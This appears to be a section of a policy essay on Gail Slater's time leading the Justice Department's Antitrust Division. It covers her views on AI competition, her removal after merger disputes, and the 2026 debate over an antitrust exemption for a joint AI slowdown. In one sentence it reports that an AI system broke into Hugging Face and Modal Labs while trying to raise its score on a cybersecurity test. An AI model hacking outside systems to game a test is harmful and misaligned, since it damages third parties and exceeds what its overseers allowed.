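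Skeptics think new technology would have overtaken Microsoft without the government's help. Manne and Auer (2023) consider today's fears about digital monopolies overblown, and their *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia* discusses the Microsoft case under the heading "We've Been Here Before". Slater cited no study that compares what happened under the Microsoft decree with what would have happened without it, as the two AT&T studies do for their case. One article in her footnotes poses the remedy's success as a question in its title, "Microsoft: A Remedial Success?" The lawsuit itself may also have made Microsoft cautious, in which case antitrust enforcement deserves credit but the remedy deserves less.

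### How different is antitrust from regulation?

"Ex post" fairly describes monopolization cases but not merger cases, in which enforcers ask a court to act on a prediction of harm. At Fordham, Slater herself wanted enforcers to watch for deals meant to keep data from rivals.

Antitrust remedies can look much like regulation. The 1956 decree kept AT&T out of the computer business for more than 25 years. After AT&T's breakup, a federal judge supervised what the regional phone companies could do until Congress replaced the breakup decree in 1996. In the Google search case, the court's order determines who may receive Google's data and on what terms, with help from a technical committee. A regulator does similar work, though this order applies to only one company. Unlike with regulation, the government normally has to prove that a company broke the law, or get it to settle, before imposing such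 duties.

The history of AT&T gives Slater a strong argument against relying on regulators. The FCC had tried for decades to encourage competition in telephone equipment and long-distance service, and Watzinger and Schnitzer found that the breakup increased innovation more than those efforts had. But this is an argument for breaking up companies, and it also counts against behavioral remedies, including the data sharing that Slater praised at Fordham.

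Her argument is weakest against safety rules. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the harm to the hospital is the same whether the developer is a monopolist or has 50 competitors. More competition could even increase the danger if developers cut testing short to release first. Slater had said at Notre Dame that antitrust was "not a cure-all", but at Fordham she warned against premature regulation without making an exception for accidents or misuse. Her point about compliance costs is a good reason to keep safety rules cheap for small firms, but it does not show that antitrust can replace those rules.

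### Is antitrust too slow for AI?

Bill Baer, who held Slater's job from 2013 to 2016, and Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the FCC, think antitrust alone cannot keep up with AI. They argued this a week after the Google remedies ruling, in Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025). The Google case had already taken almost five years, and they expected appeals to last until 2027 or 2028. They warned that by then the market may have changed so much that the original complaint no longer matters.

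Wheeler and Baer also doubted that judges are well placed to look ahead. Antitrust cases make up less than half of one percent of federal civil filings, so few judges have much experience of them. Judge Mehta wrote that the court had to "gaze into a crystal ball". Wheeler and Baer wanted Congress to set standards in advance for dominant AI companies, including fair access to data and computing power. They later repeated in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets.

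Wheeler and Baer's proposal would reach cloud computing, which the Google ruling did not. But regulators cannot predict how markets will change any better than judges can. Rules for search engines written in 2020 would probably not have covered chatbots, and the "agile" standards that Wheeler and Baer prefer could leave companies unsure what the law forbids. Slater could also reply that courts do not have to wait until a newcomer has proved itself. At Fordham, she quoted the appeals court in the Microsoft case, which said that monopolists may not squash "nascent, albeit unproven, competitors". Mark Meador, a Republican FTC commissioner, made a similar defense in *Antitrust for Digital Markets* (March 2026), where he described the urge to declare antitrust obsolete as a "temptation".

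Some free-market critics see the same mismatch in speed but want less enforcement. The American Enterprise Institute's *Antitrust Needs to Catch Up with the Pace of Technology* (2025) recommends that the government generally let fast-moving markets solve problems of market power on their own. Both camps can cite the court's late 2025 ruling in Meta's favor, which the Technology Policy Institute's *After Google and Meta* (2026) discusses. The FTC had tried to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but it had allowed both deals years earlier, and by the time of the ruling TikTok had become a major competitor.

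The FTC could have sued before those deals closed, so antitrust law did offer a faster way to protect competition. It rarely does when a company shuts out rivals by other means. The 1974 case against AT&T took ten years to change the telephone market, longer than the time since OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018.

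## What happened to her approach after the speeches?

The Antitrust Division brought no case centered on AI in the eleven months that Slater led it. Apart from the Google search remedies, its known work on AI was modest. In May 2025, news outlets reported that it was looking into whether Google had structured its deal with the chatbot start-up Character.AI to avoid a merger review. Google had hired the founders and licensed the technology without buying the company. The Division did not sue over the deal while Slater was in office. In November, it allowed Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cloud security company. It also settled a case from Kanter's time against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. That case concerned competitors sharing data through an algorithm rather than control of the AI stack.

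It would be unfair to read too much into this, since monopolization cases take years to prepare. Merger cases move faster and are a better test of how much power Slater had. US agencies finished 16 major merger investigations in 2025, compared with 27 in the first year of Trump's first term, according to figures from the law firm Dechert in Bloomberg's *‘Good Riddance’* (2026). Slater had promised to leave harmless mergers alone, so she may have wanted part of that drop. But her superiors overruled her in the most important merger dispute of her tenure.

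### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper merger

In January 2025, shortly before Slater arrived, the Justice Department sued to block Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sell the wireless networks that large offices, hospitals and universities use. The department argued that the deal would leave HPE and Cisco with more than 70% of the market, and warned of "higher prices and less innovation", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Top Trump antitrust official leaves post following disputes over big mergers* (2026).

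HPE responded by hiring well-connected Republicans. William Levi, who had been chief of staff to an attorney general in Trump's first term, brought in the strategist Arthur Schwartz and Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist close to Trump. Davis had supported Slater's appointment and praised the lawsuit. Bloomberg reported that when Slater was skeptical of HPE's arguments, Davis and Levi appealed to more senior officials, who overruled her. The department announced a settlement on a Friday night in late June, less than two weeks before the trial.

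HPE could keep Juniper if it sold one of its wireless businesses and offered competitors a license to the AI software that Juniper uses to manage networks. The sale makes this look like the kind of settlement Slater had said she would accept, but the business HPE had to sell mainly served small firms, and the lawsuit was about large ones.

In July, the department fired two of Slater's deputies, Roger Alford and Bill Rinner, who had opposed the settlement. Slater objected to the firings, according to ABA Journal's *Justice Department's head of antitrust resigns amid tensions on enforcement*. The article also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Attorney General Pam Bondi's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, had pushed the settlement through. Alford said publicly in August that the department now resolved cases "based on political connections, not the legal merits". Davis denied offering companies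 a way around Slater. When Slater left office, a federal court was still examining the settlement under an anticorruption law passed after Watergate, and lawyers expected to question Davis under oath.

Axios reported in July 2025 that US intelligence officials had urged the Justice Department to settle on national security grounds, because they thought blocking the merger would help the Chinese company Huawei. Slater had rejected this kind of argument three months before the settlement. It is hard to say how much the national security argument mattered compared with the lobbying.

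Other companies also bypassed Slater. Compass and Anywhere, the country's two largest residential real estate brokerages, hired Davis, who persuaded senior officials to skip an in-depth review of their merger, people familiar with the case told Bloomberg. Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, hired him to help settle the government's lawsuit to break it up. Slater's immediate boss, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, reportedly believed that blatant antitrust violations were rare and that quick settlements would do more to make life affordable.

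### Her removal

Slater announced on X on February 12, 2026, that she was leaving "with great sadness and abiding hope" and thanked the Division's staff. Bondi thanked Slater for her service in a separate statement, and neither gave a reason for the departure.

Most other details of her departure come from anonymous sources. They told Bloomberg that Slater had received a call from the White House personnel office, and that Davis had sped up her removal by criticizing her to Trump in a recent meeting. An official quoted by the ABA Journal said Trump backed the decision. Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026) reported that she had repeatedly lost disputes with senior officials who wanted lighter enforcement, most recently over settlement talks with Live Nation. Vance, her former boss, had stayed out of it. The Associated Press said only that she left amid tension over big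 mergers.

These accounts are consistent, although reporters covering the same small office may have relied on some of the same people. None of the accounts mentions AI. Slater lost her job after fights over network equipment, concert tickets and control of her office. Bondi had overruled her days earlier when she tried to replace her chief of staff.

Her critics said she had put herself ahead of the president. Mizelle wrote that officials must set aside "personal agendas and vendettas" to advance the president's priorities. Davis, who had implied on social media that she leaked confidential information, wrote "Good riddance". He was not a neutral critic, because companies with cases before her were paying him.

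Woodward later made a more serious argument for control by the department's leaders. He said in September 2026 that it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for them merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. An attorney general may overrule a subordinate. But Slater was herself a political appointee, confirmed by a large Senate majority, so her case did not involve career staff defying elected leaders. Woodward's argument also does not address the complaint that lobbyists had influenced the decisions.

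Slater's defenders focused on that complaint. The next day, in a letter to Bondi published by Senator Booker's office (2026), Democratic senators Cory Booker and Richard Durbin demanded records of the department's contacts with Davis and other lobbyists. They noted that Slater's second-in-command, Mark Hamer, had also just resigned. Elizabeth Wilkins, a former FTC official who heads the progressive Roosevelt Institute, said that Slater had seriously tried to examine mergers and "got very clearly slapped down".

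### Her successors

Omeed Assefi, a deputy who oversaw criminal enforcement, became acting head of the Division. In March 2026 the Justice Department settled with Live Nation, but a group of states continued the case and won a jury verdict, as FGS Global's *Candeub confirmation hearing sharpens the enforcement agenda, leaves the independence question open* reports. Companies that settle with the department can therefore still face the states in court. The states were Slater's partners in the Google search case.

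Assefi left in June, and Woodward took over direct oversight of the Division without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Woodward had favored quick settlements, which the Division had resisted. Bondi had also left by the time he took over. The Senate confirmed her successor, Todd Blanche, 50 to 49 in August, according to Roll Call's *Todd Blanche confirmed by Senate as attorney general* (2026).

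Trump chose Adam Candeub, a law professor who was then general counsel of the FCC, to replace Slater permanently. Godoy (2026) reported the choice in June in *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head*. Candeub's stated views are close to Slater's. He too reads the consumer welfare standard broadly, and at his August hearing he stood by his view that the largest technology platforms threaten political debate as well as prices. But the priorities he named were housing, health care and higher education. Former leaders of the department and the Division endorsed him in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), while Booker opposed him, citing the Division's decision to clear Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery without conditions.

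The Senate had apparently not voted on Candeub by early December 2026, and neither he nor Assefi seems to have set out a policy on competition in AI. The consultancy FGS Global thought the open question was how much freedom Candeub would have. It suggested watching whether he could choose his own deputies, which is a sensible test given what happened to Slater's deputies.

Slater has meanwhile discussed returning to private practice. She would advise companies seeking merger approval from an unpredictable administration, according to Hoffman and Goswami (2026) in *Trump antitrust chief Gail Slater plans a comeback*.

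### The request for an exemption

The largest antitrust dispute about AI so far began after Slater left, and it was more about cooperation between AI companies than exclusion. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. That same month, an AI system broke into the technology companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

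Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and that commercial competition made the dangers worse. He wanted a slowdown and an exemption from the usual ban on competitors working together. He also warned that in as little as six months, AI agents might be able to shut down the internet.

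Anthropic had explained earlier in the year that it did not want to slow down alone because doing so would mostly change who was in the lead, and might hand that lead to someone less careful. The companies would therefore have to slow down together and each verify that the others had done so.

An agreement between AI developers to pause work could be illegal. Suppose four developers promise that if one company's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, all four will stop work on similar models until they have fixed the problem. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court could see this as an agreement between competitors to limit output. Courts normally condemn such agreements as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Each company could still pause on its own, but the promises and inspections that would make a joint pause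 work are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

A court might instead apply the "rule of reason" and weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. Even then, safety might not count as a benefit. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Slater had cited that decision to senators to show that antitrust law is about more than prices, but it also makes it harder to argue that competition itself is unsafe.

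Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach certain dangerous capabilities, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He thinks such a law is unlikely to pass soon. In the meantime, he wants the Justice Department and the FTC to say which safety agreements they would judge under the rule of reason. The agencies had already opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors.

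### How officials and critics replied

Ferguson, the FTC's chair, gave the first public sign of how the administration saw Amodei's request. He stressed that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He said companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). After AI companies had taken the exemption idea to both Congress and federal regulators, the administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

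Another senior US official was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Law360 reported the comment in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

The companies also faced a private lawsuit. On September 21, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported that the suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow development, at the expense of paying subscribers. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, had responded favorably to Amodei's essay, but their public approval was not by itself an agreement to act on it.

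Some critics accepted the danger but did not want the companies to manage it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race could lead to the worst outcomes, but objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly when Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". They proposed a structure for AI safety talks between the companies, as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

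Most antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, and one recalled that industries had often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Many would welcome official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter is probably the most practical of the proposals, because companies would have to describe a specific agreement before carrying it out. But it would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.

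### What her arguments imply

Slater does not appear to have taken a public position on the exemption. Several of her arguments bear on it, some in favor and others against.

Her suspicion of large companies that ask for regulation applies most directly. Ferguson's reply is close to what she said at Fordham, and the companies now openly want the "de facto exemption" she had accused others of seeking in practice. But their reason is almost the opposite. The companies she criticized in 2025 cited the race with China, while Amodei wants to slow down.

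It is less clear that a slowdown would hurt Little Tech. If only the leaders paused, smaller developers would have time to catch up, which is one reason Anthropic wants others near the frontier to pause too. A pause would protect the leaders if it also bound the firms behind them, or if it came with costly rules for newcomers. Slater's concern about barriers to entry is therefore more a reason to examine who must pause and who may join the talks than a reason to reject every agreement.

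Her principle of fidelity to the law is clearer about who should decide. If agencies must enforce the statutes Congress passed, a general exemption has to come from Congress, not from officials promising not to enforce them, however good the reason. Felstead's law requiring developers to stop would also satisfy that principle, but it would be the kind of advance regulation Slater had warned against.
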